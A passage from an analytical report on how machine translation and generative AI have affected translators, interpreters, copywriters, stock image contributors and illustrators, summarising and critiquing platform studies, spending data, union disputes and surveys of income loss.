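Machine translation also carries risks for the people who gain from it. A tenant who relies on it, for example, cannot tell whether it has dropped a "not" from her letter. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) draws on research into how lay people use it in health care, law and migration, where users are often least able to check the result and most likely to be harmed by an error. For many of them, though, the only realistic alternative is no translation.

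### Collective action and what it has won

Most resistance by translators has been individual. The French translators who turned down post-editing in 2022 did so one at a time, and an agency refused by one freelancer can ask another. In many countries, freelancers who agree on a minimum rate may also break competition law. Quebec protects the title of certified translator, which 92% of Bowker and Rodrigues's respondents held, but clients do not have to hire someone who holds it. Translators' associations have offered training, published position papers and helped researchers run surveys. There is little sign that any of this has raised rates or stopped agencies from cutting them.

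Interpreters have organised more, partly because many of them share an employer. LanguageLine staff have been trying to form a union since 2024, and in 2025 more than 200 of them signed a petition against the reduced hours. Pay was already a complaint. Interpreters who answered a union survey that year earned an average of $20.19 an hour, according to CWA's *LanguageLine Interpreters Speak Out*. LanguageLine's parent company, the French call-centre group TP (formerly Teleperformance), has a global agreement with UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions. The interpreters cited that agreement when they asked for an elected health and safety committee. LanguageLine refused, saying it already had a committee, but the workers told the union they had never heard of it.

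They have had more success with politicians. In April 2026 New York City Council members and the city's comptroller, Mark Levine, called on the parent company to respect the interpreters' right to organise, according to CWA's *NYC Lawmakers Demand LanguageLine Solutions Respects Union Organizing*. Levine said his office was reviewing all of LanguageLine's contracts with the city. A large public client can put pressure on a contractor in ways that a few hundred employees working from home cannot. In October the dispute was still part of a wider one, in which unions at TP in several countries and supporters such as Canada's Unifor (2026) were pressing the group over the renewal of the global agreement. By then the interpreters had won public attention and a promise of steadier schedules, but no recognised union.

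Interpreters who work for US states have made more progress. In Washington State, their union, Interpreters United, defeated a petition to remove it in October 2025, and an order the following month merged its three bargaining units into one. The union has also been in a dispute with the Department of Labor and Industries over the outside contractor that schedules interpreters. In April 2026 the department announced it would seek bids to replace that contractor.

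Contract court interpreters in North Carolina were on a phased strike for higher rates in September 2026 (Pinto Ruiz, 2026, *Immigration Court Interpreters Unionize in North Carolina*). When no interpreter is available, the court postpones the case, and the person who took a day off work to attend has to come back. This harms the people interpreters exist to help, as one striker acknowledged, but it also keeps the state from ignoring a strike for long. Translators don't have this leverage over their clients. If every post-editor at a subtitling agency stopped work, the agency would still have the machine translation, and some of its customers would accept it.

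## Copywriters and other freelance writers

Copywriters write the text that businesses use to sell things, such as advertisements, product descriptions, company blogs and emails to customers. Few clients had used software that could write a usable advertisement before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so copywriters had much less warning than translators, who had years to watch machine translation improve.

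Official statistics are little help in showing what happened next because the US government counts copywriters together with novelists and scriptwriters. Freelance platforms are a better source. Studies based on their data cover anyone who sells writing online, including copywriters and ghostwriters, and several also include designers and illustrators.

### The first months after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who sold writing, editing and proofreading with people in occupations where ChatGPT was less useful. After ChatGPT came out, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. Designers and artists had similar losses after the image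 generators DALL·E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022, with 2.1% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings.

The 2% drop in jobs is misleadingly small. Most Upwork freelancers start no new job in a typical month, and the method used to handle so many zeros distorts the result, as it does in Qiao and colleagues' study of translators, so the 2% is not a true percentage. The earnings figure is distorted in the same way. Hui and colleagues' more detailed estimates are easier to interpret. A writer's chance of starting at least one job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and writers who did find work got about 4.7% fewer jobs. Combining the two (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86) shows that the average writer was starting roughly 14% fewer jobs. The direction of the results held up when the researchers tried other methods, including some designed for counts with many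 zeros.

Freelancers who had earned more on Upwork before ChatGPT lost at least as much as the rest, and Hui and colleagues found signs that they lost more, in both writing and image work. One possible reason is that AI helped weaker writers more than strong ones. Another is that established freelancers kept charging high prices after a nearly free alternative appeared. A third is that people who seldom found work had little to lose. Many of these estimates are not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

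The sample also includes only profiles visible in April 2023, so it misses anyone who had already closed an account, and some of those people had probably lost the most. For the image generators, the data cover only about four months before the first release, which is a short time to check whether designers and other freelancers had been following parallel trends.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted the jobs clients posted on a large platform rather than the jobs freelancers won. They sorted postings by the skills clients asked for, and compared writing and coding with work they called "manual-intensive", little of which AI could do. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding had fallen 21% relative to the manual group. Postings for image work fell 17% after the image generators came out. The data covered 1.4 million postings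 from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, which also reports that postings for writing alone fell by over 30%.

The gap between 2% and 21% is smaller than it looks. The loss in Hui and colleagues' data is nearer 14% after correcting for the zeros, and their data stop three months earlier than the other study's. The 21% is a fall in demand, while Hui and colleagues measure work per freelancer, which falls less than demand if some freelancers give up.

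The larger problem with a figure like 21% is that it depends on what happened to the comparison group. If clients save money on articles and spend it on other freelance work, the comparison group grows because of AI, and the gap between the groups overstates the loss to writers. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports both the fall in postings and the gap. It sorts more than 3 million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 narrow types of work: 12 that a chatbot could replace, 59 that it could assist and 45 that it hardly affected. Postings for replaceable work fell 7% after ChatGPT, but they fell 25% relative to unaffected work, because unaffected work was growing. Writers who lost clients would have noticed the 7% drop, while the 25% is an estimate of how far postings fell below what they would have been without ChatGPT.

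The averages also hide large differences between types of work, as these estimates from Teutloff and colleagues show.

| Type of work | Change in postings, relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About Us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Writing about real estate | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

A company's "About Us" page is among the most self-contained kinds of paid writing. The client can supply the facts in a few lines, read the draft in a minute and publish it the same day. The fall in replaceable work was also concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last one to three weeks. Both patterns fit the idea that buyers first replace people on tasks they can separate from other work.

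Teutloff and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-4o, to decide which types of work a chatbot could replace, and overruled it where they disagreed. They did this after ChatGPT's release, when people already had some idea of who was losing work, so the outcome they were trying to explain may have influenced how they sorted the work. But few people would have classified the writing of "About Us" pages differently.

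Teutloff and colleagues report that Lysyakov and Viswanathan found image generators led less successful designers to leave an online crowdsourcing platform, while more capable ones moved to complex work that AI could not yet do. This may still be consistent with the finding that top freelancers lost at least as much as others, because a designer who moves to harder work can still end up with fewer jobs.

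Knowledge at Wharton describes research on 312,143 freelancers that found much less damage. Total earnings and contracts on the platform stayed steady after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers who had been active for at least three months beforehand sent 51% to 62% fewer bids, while many newcomers joined. Writers could still have lost heavily if other work grew, as it did in Teutloff and colleagues' data. The fall in bids is harder to interpret, because some of the earlier freelancers would have left anyway.

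Rising interest rates are another possible explanation for all these early losses. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, a month before OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, and companies that need to save money often cut marketing first. Comparing writers with other freelancers removes this effect only if a downturn hits all freelance work equally, but a company can probably postpone a blog post more easily than a website repair.

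### What has happened to demand since 2023

Newer data make a general marketing slump less likely as the main cause. Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compared how common 63 kinds of freelance work were in ChatGPT conversations with how each kind's share of Upwork postings changed. From early 2023 to early 2025, postings for content writing, which includes blog posts and marketing copy, fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Over the next year, content writing's share of postings fell again, from about 1.8% to 1.3%, while the shares of digital marketing, brand strategy and lead generation rose. Clients were still hiring freelancers for other marketing work but commissioning less writing.

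Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample, and business writing another 10.2%. Together they accounted for under 2% of Upwork postings in early 2026. Of the 63 kinds of work, 43 followed the pattern that substitution would produce, losing share if people used ChatGPT for them relatively often and gaining share if people used it for them relatively little. If ChatGPT use had nothing to do with demand for freelancers, about half should have followed that pattern.

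The other 20 did not fit, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed over the period. Much of the writing people do in ChatGPT also doesn't replace a writer, since someone who asks it to polish a cover letter was never going to hire one. The figures for writing are still notable because OpenAI and Upwork, which published them, don't have much to gain from announcing that ChatGPT took work from Upwork's writers.

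The share of Upwork postings for art and illustration also fell between early 2025 and early 2026, by 0.14 percentage points to 1.1%. Graphic design lost the same number of points but still made up more than a tenth of all postings. Video and animation gained 1.4 points, despite the arrival of AI video generators. Video probably held up longer than writing because a prompt can produce a finished paragraph, while turning raw clips into a usable advertisement still takes editing.

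### Reputation, price and commoditization

When clients come to see writers as interchangeable, experience and satisfied past clients should give a writer less of an advantage than before. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested whether this has happened on Upwork. They took every searchable profile in March 2026, kept the 49,610 people who had won at least one contract in 2022, and tracked their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

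For each three-month period, Siddiq and Zhang trained a statistical model to predict how many contracts each person would win. The model used four kinds of information about each person, which were their self-description, their education and work history, their reputation on the platform, and their hourly rate. They then divided each prediction into four parts, one for each kind of information, using Shapley values. This method from game theory adds the four kinds of information in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. If the average person scores 0.65 on the model's scale and one copywriter scores 0.95, the extra 0.30 might consist of 0.05 for her self-description, 0.08 for her education and work history, 0.15 for her reputation and 0.02 for her rate.

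Finally, they compared how these parts changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed work. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of self-description, work history and reputation fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients now put less weight on experience and reputation, and more on price.

This first result is weaker than it sounds. The four parts must add up to the predicted number of contracts, so when translators and writers win fewer contracts, some of the parts must fall, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. Profile text also indicates a person's occupation. If clients simply bought less copywriting from everyone, the word "copywriter" would predict fewer contracts, and the contribution of profile text would fall even if clients cared about experience as much as ever. An hourly rate is a much weaker sign of occupation,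 so its contribution would not fall in the same way.

Siddiq and Zhang's second test is more convincing because it compares people within the same kind of work. They split freelancers into halves by how much their profile and reputation had helped them before ChatGPT, and separately by hourly rate. In both splits, the top half used to win more contracts. The table shows how the number of contracts and the top half's lead changed in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work.

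| | Since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Lead of freelancers with the strongest profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of freelancers with the highest rates | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

Translation is the most exposed work here, with a score of 0.8. Copywriting scores 0.615, so if the effects grow in proportion to exposure, copywriters' losses would be about three-quarters of those in the table. Most freelancers won no contracts in a typical quarter, so these percentages, like Hui and colleagues' 2%, probably understate the real falls.

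Siddiq and Zhang tested whether chance could produce these results by shuffling the exposure scores at random among the 102 kinds of work and repeating the analysis 2,000 times. Even for the last four quarters, 17% of the shuffles changed the lead of the strongest profiles by at least as much as in the real data, and 12% did so for the lead of the highest rates. Neither result is strong on its own, but only 0.5% of the shuffles reduced both leads by as much at once, so the combination is harder to attribute to chance.

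The exposure scores also miss AI that makes pictures. Graphic design scores 0 and illustration 0.05, although image generators have competed with both since 2022. Designers who lost work to AI therefore count as unaffected, which makes the estimated losses for writers too small. Like the earlier Upwork study, this one leaves out people who had closed their accounts before the researchers collected the profiles.

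Clients have a reason to pay less for experience if AI narrows the difference between good and mediocre writers. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%, with larger gains for the weaker writers. A client who expects every bidder to use ChatGPT may pick the cheapest. Alternatively, clients may no longer trust what freelancers write about themselves, now that anyone can produce a polished profile. Siddiq and Zhang doubt that distrust explains everything, because degrees and past jobs, which are harder to fake, seemed to lose value as well. But that evidence comes from their weaker first test, so distrust could still be the full explanation.

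### What companies spent on AI instead

A client who stops posting writing jobs may have turned to AI, cut the budget or asked staff to do the writing. The Ramp payment records that Stevens analysed come closer to showing which, because they cover the same companies' spending on both freelancers and AI. Freelance marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

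The fall in the marketplaces' share exaggerates what freelancers lost. If a company spends $10,000 of its $1 million budget on freelancers, and still spends $10,000 when its budget has grown to $4 million, the share drops from 1% to 0.25% even though freelancers earn as much in total as before. Something like this must have happened, because the share had been falling for years before total spending on the marketplaces began to shrink steadily in the second half of 2024.

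Stevens then estimated how much AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance spending. He sorted companies by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in spring 2022, then compared how the more and less dependent groups changed. Among the most dependent companies, each dollar cut from marketplaces came with $0.03 of extra spending on AI. In the next group the figure was $0.30, although that group's change in AI spending was significant only in the final quarter. The paper's figures for the most dependent group do not quite agree. A ratio of $0.03 would make AI about 33 times cheaper, but the introduction gives a figure of 20 to 25 times. The ratio summarises a 15-point fall in the marketplace share and a 0.8-point rise in the AI share, which would give about $0.05.

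These ratios don't prove that AI did the work that freelancers used to do. They compare two changes in spending, and the data don't include what either payment bought. A company that lets its Upwork designer go after finishing a website, then buys ChatGPT for its accountants, would produce the same ratio as one that replaced its copywriter with AI. The marketplaces in the data also include Toptal and Catalant, which mostly supply software developers and business consultants.

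Stevens points out that the records leave out several costs of using AI. They include only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that writes its advertisements with Google's or Microsoft's tools appears to have spent nothing on AI. They also leave out the engineers and servers a company may need, and the time staff spend writing prompts and checking results. A company that used to pay $100 for an article and now pays $3 for AI appears to save $97. If an employee who costs $40 an hour spends an hour getting the article right, the company saves only $57.

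Marketplace spending by the most dependent companies was unusually high in late 2021, which pushes the estimate in the same direction. Some were probably in the middle of a big project and would have cut back anyway. The estimate counts those cuts as money saved by AI, which makes AI look cheaper than it is.

Stevens is director of applied sciences at Ramp, whose customers made these payments, and outside researchers cannot easily check the analysis. Ramp's customers are probably also quicker to buy new software than most businesses. Still, the records show, as platform data do not, that the companies that had relied most on freelancers in 2022 went on to spend the largest share of their budgets on AI, as one would expect if many of them were replacing freelancers with AI.

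### Rewriting machine drafts

Some clients who write their own copy with AI still need writers. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on interviews with freelancers to describe a common sequence. The client generates the text, notices that it sounds like a machine or gets something wrong, then hires a freelancer to fix the draft and pays less than for original work.

This is much like the post-editing that translators do, but writers have less guidance on fees. Translators' associations publish guidance on rates, as Rajpal notes, and agencies have had years to settle what to charge for post-editing. As with translators, the lower fee keeps up a copywriter's hourly income only if repairing a draft is much quicker than writing from scratch. That may be possible when the draft needs a lighter tone, but it is much harder when the draft contains invented facts, because the writer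 has to check every claim.

Writers who use AI themselves can also earn less for it. Rajpal cites experiments by Jin Kim and colleagues in which people paid less for work done with AI's help, even when its quality was the same. This gives a copywriter who works faster with ChatGPT a good reason not to mention it.

Rajpal's larger argument is that repair work is a trap. Freelancers mostly learn by doing paid jobs, so a writer who spends two years removing errors from machine drafts gets two years less practice at writing. If AI then improves so much that drafts need no repair, that writer has lost the old skill without gaining a new one. The second half of this argument is a prediction. Rajpal's interviews also come from a study still in progress, with no figures for how many clients work this way or how much less they pay. In translation, some companies now skip human correction altogether,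 which gives the prediction some support.

Upwork's data provide little evidence that repairing AI text has become a growing speciality there. Chin and colleagues include requests to improve AI output in their count of AI-related postings. The share of tasks in AI-related postings that involved AI-generated writing fell between 2023 and 2025, while the shares for video production and social media campaigns rose. The number of these writing jobs could still have grown if AI-related postings grew fast enough overall.

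### Freelancers in Bangladesh

Many freelancers who sell writing and design on these platforms live in poorer countries, where a rate that looks low to an American client can support a family. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Nine worked in marketing and writing, 11 in design and media, nine in software, and one did small website tasks. Most were students, and 18 supported their families fully or in part.

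Twenty-one of the 30 used generative AI in their work, and 16, including 13 of those users, said it was replacing freelance work. Eleven of the 16 thought this would mainly affect someone else, such as beginners, people who had not updated their skills or people in another line of work. One web developer thought AI was very bad for design and content writing but that demand for web work remained high. A digital marketer said AI would replace people who could not do anything, while those who were fairly good would use it as a tool.

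Their accounts of prices were less reassuring. One interviewee, whom Hasan calls Sajjad Hossain, said that freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, and that people now do it for $1 to $3. "The easier the work became, the more the pricing came down," he said. He had left graphic design for academic writing, which is not much safer. A woman who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing said that when she asked clients why they offered less than her price, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too."

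That client may never have opened ChatGPT. The belief that AI could do the job was enough to push the price down. This kind of loss would not appear in a count of postings or contracts, since the client still hires someone, but it would appear in records of what clients pay for the same task over time.

Hasan calls the freelancers' position an adoption bind. Each freelancer has good reason to use AI, because those who don't will be slower than their competitors. But when everyone uses it, clients learn that the task takes minutes instead of days and pay less. Suppose a writer takes four hours over a $20 article and AI reduces this to one hour. If the price stays at $20, her hourly earnings quadruple. If competition brings it down to $5, she earns the same per hour as before and needs four times as many clients to fill her day. If she then stopped using AI, she would earn $5 for four hours'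 work.

Hasan presents the bind as a hypothesis to test, not a measured effect. Only three of the 30 participants described pressure on prices directly, none said that their own use of AI had lowered their rates, and the clients' side is second-hand. Most were young people recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups. Hossain himself first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then both AI and template services such as Canva. An oversupply of freelancers was pushing prices down long before 2022, and AI probably made the oversupply worse by letting more beginners offer passable work.

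Hasan's worry about beginners has some support in the platform data. Newcomers use small jobs, such as a $5 logo or a short product description, to get the first few reviews that lead to better work. Teutloff and colleagues found that postings asking for novices fell even in work that AI assists without replacing, and Chin and colleagues report that clients' demand has shifted towards finished products and larger projects. If AI does the small jobs, experienced freelancers may be secure for a while, but it becomes harder for newcomers to establish themselves.

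### Upwork's case for bigger projects

The platforms give a more optimistic account, in which more valuable jobs replace simple ones. According to Chin and colleagues, earlier Upwork research found growing demand for complex services in which freelancers use or supervise AI, while small tasks done with AI became more common but paid less. In their own data, clients offer fixed budgets about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same kind posted in the same month.

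For work paid by the hour, however, clients offered only about 1.5% more for AI-related jobs than for comparable ones. The freelancers they hired worked about 41% more hours on the AI-related jobs in the first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore seem to reflect more hours of work, not higher hourly pay. This still helps freelancers who have trouble finding enough work, but it is less helpful to those who used to live on a few well-paid assignments. In Siddiq and Zhang's data, freelancers with high rates have lately been losing their lead in the work most exposed to AI.

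The comparison also covers two kinds of posting at the same time, and posted budgets are offers, not payments. It does not show that the total value of work on Upwork is growing, or that the people who lost writing jobs are winning the new projects. The largest category of AI-related work in 2025 was building chatbots and machine-learning models, at 17.8% of the tasks. A copywriter who has lost her work writing product descriptions cannot immediately bid for those projects. She has a better chance with social media campaigns or marketing automation, where knowing how to sell things still helps.

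Yiu and colleagues, whose research Chin and colleagues summarise, found that freelancers in work more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts, although skills specific to one field limited how far they could go. Learning new skills takes unpaid time, and freelancers have no employer to train them. *Upskilling with Generative AI*, a 2026 survey of 71 Upwork freelancers that Rajpal co-wrote, found that they used AI to plan their learning and explore unfamiliar skills but did not trust it as their main teacher, partly because checking its answers took so long. Rajpal describes a shift from learning in order to grow to learning in order to survive. The survey reached mostly people who already used AI to learn, and it did not measure whether any of them earned more as a result.

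## Illustrators and stock image contributors

Illustrators and photographers have competed with image generators since the summer of 2022, a few months longer than copywriters have competed with ChatGPT. The effect on an artist's income depended on how the artist sold pictures. Stock libraries such as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock hold millions of ready-made images and pay the contributor a small share each time a customer licenses one. Commissioned illustrators make a picture to a client's brief for an agreed fee. Other artists post work online for free to build an audience, then sell subscriptions, books or custom drawings to their followers. Many artists work in more than one of these markets, but the evidence differs so much between the three that an average across them means little.

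### How stock libraries pay contributors

Stock libraries usually pay the contributor between 15% and 40% of each licence, according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023). The share is 33% on the large marketplace studied in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025). If a customer there pays $30 a month for ten images, each image costs $3 and its contributor gets about $1. In the study's data, 73% of images had never sold.

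The marketplace sets one price for all its images, so contributors can't respond to new competition by cutting their prices or charging more for better work. Competition instead lowers the chance that any one image sells.

### A marketplace before and after AI images

In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Contributors had to label these images, and the company, worried about copyright, did not let them use AI for pictures of real brands. This ban gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They collected about 3.3 million images from 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brands such as Starbucks and Chanel, and compared what happened under the brand names and under terms like "tennis ball". The table shows the estimates in Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), an updated version of the study.

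| Change relative to brand searches | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

For every 100 images sold before, about 182 sold afterwards, 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. Contributors still got a third of the price of each sale, but most sales now went to people using AI. The number of images grew faster than sales, so the average new image was about 23% less likely to sell (1.82 ÷ 2.36 = 0.77).

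Sales of non-AI images fell by about the same proportion as the number of artists making them, so average sales per artist seem to have stayed about the same. But Goldberg found signs that the weaker artists were the ones who left. If so, those who stayed used to sell more than the average and have lost sales too. Some of the artists who left may also have switched to making AI images, in which case they kept their income.

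Some artists stopped uploading before they had any AI competitors on the site. According to Goldberg and Lam, the number of artists uploading non-AI images fell by about 16% relative to the brand searches in the six months between the announcement and the change. These artists may have expected to lose to AI images, or left in protest. But by then customers could already make generic pictures elsewhere, and would have had more trouble making a usable picture of a real Starbucks. If that is why sales fell, the marketplace's policy caused less of the damage than the estimates imply, though AI would still be responsible. The gap would also look too large if artists moved from generic subjects, such as tennis balls, to brands. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with differently matched comparison groups and got largely the same results.

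Customers gained from the change. The quality of new images rose by 10% on a measure that uses past sales to predict which pictures buyers will want. Sales grew by the largest percentage under search terms with few images, where customers might previously have found nothing suitable. AI images also came closest to taking over completely in these small markets. A slightly larger share of non-AI artists remained in searches for pictures of people. Contributors need a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which is difficult to supply when an AI-generated face happens to resemble somebody.

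The libraries themselves have not clearly gained from AI. Getty Images called off its $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock in mid-2026 after a regulatory problem in Britain (Ray, 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*). Getty now plans a prepackaged Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy in which the company agrees on terms with its creditors before it files. Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, attributes the planned bankruptcy mainly to debt and legal bills, and says AI has also reduced the company's margins.

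### What the libraries pay for training

Stock libraries can sell their whole collections as AI training data, as well as individual images. Image generators learn from pictures paired with descriptions, and contributors had already been writing titles and tags for their pictures for years so that customers could find them.

Shutterstock licensed images to AI developers, including OpenAI, and set up a Contributor Fund to share some of the money with the people who made them. It also refused AI images from other companies' generators, saying it cannot tell which model produced most of them and so cannot make sure that the artists behind them are paid. TurboSquid, a 3D model library that takes part in the data deals, says on its help page *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?* that contributors can opt out and that they receive pooled payments every three to six months.

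The payments are very small. The photographer Kneschke asked 58 others what they had received, and PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reported the results. The median payment was $0.0069 per image and the median portfolio had 2,112 images, so a photographer at both medians would have got about $14.60, roughly the income from 15 ordinary licences at $1 each. The photographer with the highest payment per image got about $56 in total.

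Adobe pays contributors a bonus for the use of their work in training Firefly, its image generator. With the first bonus, in September 2023, Adobe (2023) told contributors that their existing agreement already covered training and that the bonus was not guaranteed. It has paid one each September since, most recently on 17 September 2026. The largest amount RedShark News could find in user forums in 2025 was around $400 for 10,000 photos, or about four cents each.

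Adobe's 2025 Firefly bonus depended on which images Adobe had considered for training over the previous 12 months and how often those images were licensed in that time, according to *Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors* (2025). The bonus shrinks as a contributor's sales fall, so it cannot do much to compensate those who lose sales to AI images. AI images also qualify, so some of the money goes to the people who submit them.

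### Commissioned illustration

Commissioned illustrators can change their prices, and the best evidence on what happens when they do comes from a Chinese platform where clients order pictures from artists. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) uses the unexpected leak of an advanced image generator to compare work that the tool could do with work that it could not. The average price fell, but the number of orders rose enough to increase total revenue. Established artists kept most of the market.

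Optimists about AI predict this outcome, and it happened mainly because people ordered more cheap pictures for themselves. Expensive commercial orders contributed much less to the increase. Personal buyers seem to have been waiting for a lower price, while a magazine needs only one cover per issue, whatever the price. An illustrator who lives on corporate work could therefore do badly even while the market's revenue grows. As with post-editing, illustrators also gain from charging less only if AI saves them enough time on each order.

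Clients on Western platforms seem to have behaved differently, since Demirci and colleagues found a 17% fall in postings for image work.

Some clients now pay for work made without AI. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026). About a third said that bosses or clients discouraged them from using AI, another third were encouraged to use it, and the rest reported neither. Freelancers were more often discouraged, while employees were more often encouraged. One illustrator said that publishers strictly forbade AI but that advertising clients were less strict. Another said that an art director who caught an illustrator using it would blacklist them immediately. These restrictions protect illustrators in those fields, but illustrators may have to spend time showing that they drew the picture. One artist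 now records the making of most pieces in case someone falsely accuses them of using AI.

### Pixiv and the competition for attention

Artists who post their work for free can still lose viewers when AI images arrive, and eventually the income that depends on those viewers. The most detailed study of this concerns Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art with more than 100 million registered users. Artists there sell monthly subscriptions and take paid requests, and many use the site to advertise books they sell elsewhere.

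On 3 October 2022 a US company released the NovelAI Image Generator, which was unusually good at anime-style images and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated. Only 4% of new comics were, because a comic needs the same character to look the same in every panel, and the generator drew the hair or clothes differently each time. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used this difference to measure the generator's effect on people who were already posting before the launch. It compared 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists, using all 10.5 million posts the two groups made from April 2021 to March 2023.

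Only 0.49% of these illustrators went on to post mostly AI images. Nearly 90% of the AI images came from illustrators who joined after the launch. These newcomers posted about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators averaged 1.56. Pixiv asks everyone to label AI images and runs its own detection software, but some artists may have used AI for sketches without saying so.

After the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, or about one fewer picture every six months for the average illustrator. Uploads by the two groups had followed parallel trends in the preceding months, and Kim and colleagues used a statistical model designed for counts with many zeros, so the estimate avoids the distortion that affects several of the freelance platform studies.

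The effect varied with how much people posted. The most prolific 1% cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, but they call this speculative. The pattern helps explain why earlier studies of popular artists found larger effects. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin found that digital artists on the site DeviantArt published 21% fewer works than craft artists after the site introduced its own generator in November 2022. DeviantArt began including members' art in its training data by default on the same day, so some digital artists may have published less in protest or to protect their work.

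Illustrators who linked to shops or subscription pages in most of their posts cut uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the others. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems that people stop posting when they stop earning, because it depends partly on the comparison group. Comic artists who sold their work posted about 12% more after the launch, relative to other comic artists, which would widen the gap even if commercial illustrators hadn't posted less.

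#### Where AI images flooded a franchise

Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art, so Kim and colleagues could also check whether artists did worse in franchises with more AI images. They sorted posts into 58 categories, most of them franchises such as Pokémon or Naruto. For each category, they took the monthly number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted after the launch and divided it by the monthly number of all illustrations posted before the launch. The video game *Genshin Impact* was among the most affected, with a ratio of around 0.6, while the ratio for the manga series *Jujutsu Kaisen* was almost zero.

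Illustrators cut their uploads more in franchises with higher scores. On the fitted line, the fall in uploads was about 7% deeper at a score of 0.5 than at zero. The evidence for this link is weak. If there were no real link, one at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in 13 (p = 0.075).

The link with attention is much stronger. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and each bookmark is dated, so the researchers could count a picture's new bookmarks each month. After the launch, bookmarks on illustrations made without AI fell by roughly 30% relative to comics. In a franchise with a score of 0.5, they fell about 45% further than in one with a score of zero. AI illustrations less than about three months old averaged 63 bookmarks a month, against 75 for human ones, so viewers did not ignore them.

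The loss of bookmarks probably matters more than the loss of uploads, because people usually have to see an artist's work before they subscribe. But AI images did not spread across franchises at random, since their makers chose ones with plenty of pictures to train on and owners who seldom sue. Those franchises may differ in other ways too. For example, a popular game that was past its peak could lose viewers even without AI.

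Illustrators also moved away from competition with AI images. Pixiv posts carry tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform", which viewers use to search. For the 15% of illustrators whose usual tags AI images had taken over most, the most heavily affected tags made up about a fifth of the tags they used before the launch. That share then fell by about two percentage points, while other illustrators used these tags slightly more. The illustrators whose franchises had the most AI images also branched out, for instance by drawing Naruto characters as well as Pokémon. The number of franchises they drew each month rose by an average of 0.06 per person relative to other illustrators. Both changes were small. Some of the change in tags might have happened anyway, because people selected for using certain tags heavily in one period tend to use them less in the next.

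The data stop after six months, and in May 2023 Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI images. Kim and colleagues also had no record of what the artists earned, so a drop in uploads could mean that an artist gave up, posted on another site or spent more time on paid requests.

### What the surveys can and cannot tell

Surveys do ask about income, and their results look contradictory until one checks who answered which question.

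The largest survey is from Japan, where the Freelance League of Japan received 24,991 replies to an online questionnaire. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 12% had lost income to AI in the past year. Of all respondents, 9.3% had lost between 10% and 50% of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half. If everyone had started with the same income, the group's total loss would have been about 2% to 7%. Even so, 88.6% saw AI as a threat to their livelihood.

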